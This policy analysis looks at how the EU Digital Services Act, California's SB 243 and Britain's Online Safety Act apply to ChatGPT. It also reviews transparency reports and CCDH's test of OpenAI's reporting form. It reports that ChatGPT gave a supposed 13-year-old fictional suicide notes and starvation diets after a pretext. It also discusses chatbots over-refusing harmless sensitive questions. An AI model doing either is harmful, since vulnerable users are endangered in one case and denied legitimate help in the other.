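The argument against applying the DSA's search engine duties to all of ChatGPT is that the Commission counted only search users and used only the definition of a search engine. OpenAI could say that a related system is one that helps run the search engine, such as the software that ranks sources, and that a conversation about loneliness is a separate service. Earlier designations give this some support, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and WhatsApp for its public broadcasting feature, Channels, but neither for private messages. According to The Next Web, Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears that the law's strongest duties don't cover emotional dependency and manipulative design in chatbots.

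Snapchat and WhatsApp are imperfect precedents because their private messages pass between people and are separate from the public features. In ChatGPT, one model answers everything in the same window and determines when to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that it searched for 46% of queries. If the law covered only replies that used search, it might cover a teenager's question about diets but not the follow-up request for a 500-calorie meal plan. That boundary would be close to unworkable, which is a good practical reason to treat chat as a related system. A court could still decide that lawmakers need to fix the problem.

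Agent actions fit the law even less well. If an agent posts an advertisement on Facebook, the post becomes content on a platform that already has DSA duties. An email to one person is not public, and a purchase is hardly content at all. The strongest legal basis for covering agents is probably the duty to assess risks before launching a critical new feature, since an agent that searches the web and then acts on what it finds starts by using the designated search engine. But this duty would make the provider examine prompt injection or mistaken purchases only as risks of a search service, and it would not give the person waiting outside an apartment for a keyboard any right against the agent's owner.

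Other EU rules don't obviously fill the gap. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risks, but The Next Web reports that the experts advising on it singled out dangers such as biological weapons, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. These are very different from a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot.

The designation also leaves out ChatGPT's competitors for now. The law firm Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants with web search to study the designation closely. An assistant inside a social network can already be covered through that network, as Grok is through X. A source at the Commission told Agence Europe that ChatGPT would have been classified differently if it had been built into a social network.

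### What the 2025 transparency reports cover

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish DSA reports on their moderation in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers January to December 2025 and five services: ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, OpenAI's developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. During the year, OpenAI received no DSA orders from national authorities to remove illegal content or provide information. It therefore moderated content in the EU in response to its own monitoring and to reports from users and outside organisations.

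The detailed counts are in spreadsheets that follow a template for all kinds of online services, and they are easy to misunderstand. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so if it warned 1,000 people and suspended 10, the total for that category would be 1,010. One offence can also appear several times, for example when OpenAI removes a custom GPT and closes its maker's account. OpenAI sorts user reports by the alleged violation, even if reviewers later found a different one or none.

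OpenAI's published response times also need careful reading. The figure for a broad category, such as the protection of minors, is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. If a category had two subcategories, one with 1,000 reports and a median of 1 hour and the other with 2 reports and a median of 99 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours, even though almost all the reports were in the first. A published time of "0 hours" means up to half an hour.

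A more serious gap is that this kind of report covers moderation of what users provide and leaves out dangerous replies from ChatGPT itself. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described its task as dealing with violations in content that users supply or publish and in outside material that appears in search results. The death of Adam Raine raised the question of what ChatGPT had written to him, which a count of moderated user content does not show.

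The 2024 report also contains little information about accuracy. OpenAI said that trained staff usually review the individual violations that can lead to a closed account. It also said that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal measure combining precision with the share of violations caught. That is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how many flags were wrong before or after the update.

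Anthropic's report covers only May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that the company considers within the scope of the DSA. The report's overview does not list those features, but they evidently include web search, because Anthropic describes how it and its search supplier block illegal web addresses. Anthropic notes that the EU's template does not always suit a service like Claude.

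The two companies' totals are not comparable because OpenAI includes its main chat interface, while Anthropic includes only part of its service. Anthropic's report also does not show how many of the company's 1.45 million worldwide bans in late 2025 affected Europeans. The Commission could solve much of this by creating a separate template for chatbots, with counts of harmful replies, mistaken refusals and actions by agents.

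### Testing OpenAI's reporting form

Users in the EU can report illegal content to OpenAI through an online form. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested how OpenAI handles these reports. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to act in the European Union*, researchers opened an account as "Mimi", a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily comply, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation.

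ChatGPT's replies included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. The next day, the researchers individually reported the 20 replies they considered most harmful, then monitored the inbox for two weeks. OpenAI answered one report after seven days and left the other 19 unanswered. It did not specify which report it was answering or offer a next step.

This is a poor result for a form meant to protect people, but the test was small. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI's software may have treated them as a single complaint, which would make them closer to one trial than to 20. CCDH measured only whether OpenAI replied. OpenAI may have read the reports or used them to correct the model without telling Mimi. CCDH's account includes no comment from the company.

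It is also unclear how often the failure to reply broke the law. The DSA's reporting rules concern illegal content, and a starvation diet for a 13-year-old is dangerous but not necessarily illegal. The rules were also written for material posted by someone other than the provider, whereas Mimi was reporting the provider's own product. A child filling in the form will not know this and should at least get an acknowledgement and a link to help.

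Other companies also have trouble with this duty. KPMG found that 43% of the DSA audit reports for 2024–25 were negative about how services notified people of decisions on what they had reported, the worst result for any rule. A larger test could use 200 accounts in several countries and languages, and a mix of clearly illegal, harmful and harmless material. The researchers should then check whether ChatGPT still gives the same replies a month later, because that matters more than the email.

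### California and Britain

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is specifically about conversations. It took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is closer to the DSA, because it was written for search engines and for services where users see one another's content.

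| | EU: Digital Services Act | California: SB 243 | Britain: Online Safety Act, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Disputed | Covered | Covered mainly if the chatbot searches the web or can produce pornography |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, with audits | Publish and follow a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and to children |
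| Who can act | European Commission and national regulators | Injured users, who can sue | Ofcom |

The Californian approach avoids the argument about whether chat is a related system. It also lets families sue directly for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. But a provider can comply without helping much. From July 2027, companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services, yet by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had already referred Raine to such services more than 100 times. The DSA is vaguer and slower, but it could require OpenAI to find out whether the referrals work.

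Under the original British act, a chatbot could escape regulation entirely if it only talked to its user and did not search the web or produce pornography. In February 2026, the British government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. These duties would still not cover legal conversations that make a vulnerable person's condition worse.

### Would heavy duties cause over-blocking?

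Critics often object that laws like these punish only one kind of mistake. They argue that if a company can lose 6% of its revenue for missing harmful content and nothing for refusing a harmless request, it will refuse too much. Anthropic's stricter filtering of Fable 5 after the US government restricted the model gives this some support. If OpenAI were worried about the DSA, it might similarly stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide in any detail, which would fail nurses, bereaved parents and people who want to talk about how they feel.

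Defenders of the DSA argue that one dangerous response from ChatGPT would not automatically lead to a fine. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the board of national regulators interprets the risk duties as applying to a service's design and large-scale effects, not individual items. Measures must also be proportionate and respect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so OpenAI would have to assess systematic over-blocking as a risk too.

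The law also lets users challenge moderation decisions. Online platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions in two years, or 30% of those appealed, according to Agence Europe. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own rules rather than removing content reported as illegal, according to the Commission. Those decisions may still reflect the law's influence, since a company that fears a fine can write stricter rules and then enforce them.

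The reply is also less convincing for chatbots than for social networks. Someone whose post disappears from a social network can contest the removal, but someone who gets an evasive answer about medicines from a chatbot may not realise that a safeguard was involved, and may have no decision to appeal. Over-blocking by ChatGPT would therefore be harder to see in the complaint figures.

The Commission could better control refusals of harmless questions through the risk assessment. It could ask OpenAI to test ChatGPT each year on a fixed set of harmless but sensitive questions written by doctors, teachers and crisis counsellors, and to publish the share that ChatGPT refuses or answers uselessly. If a safeguard halved dangerous replies but raised refusals of harmless questions from 2% to 20%, the Commission would have good grounds to call it disproportionate.
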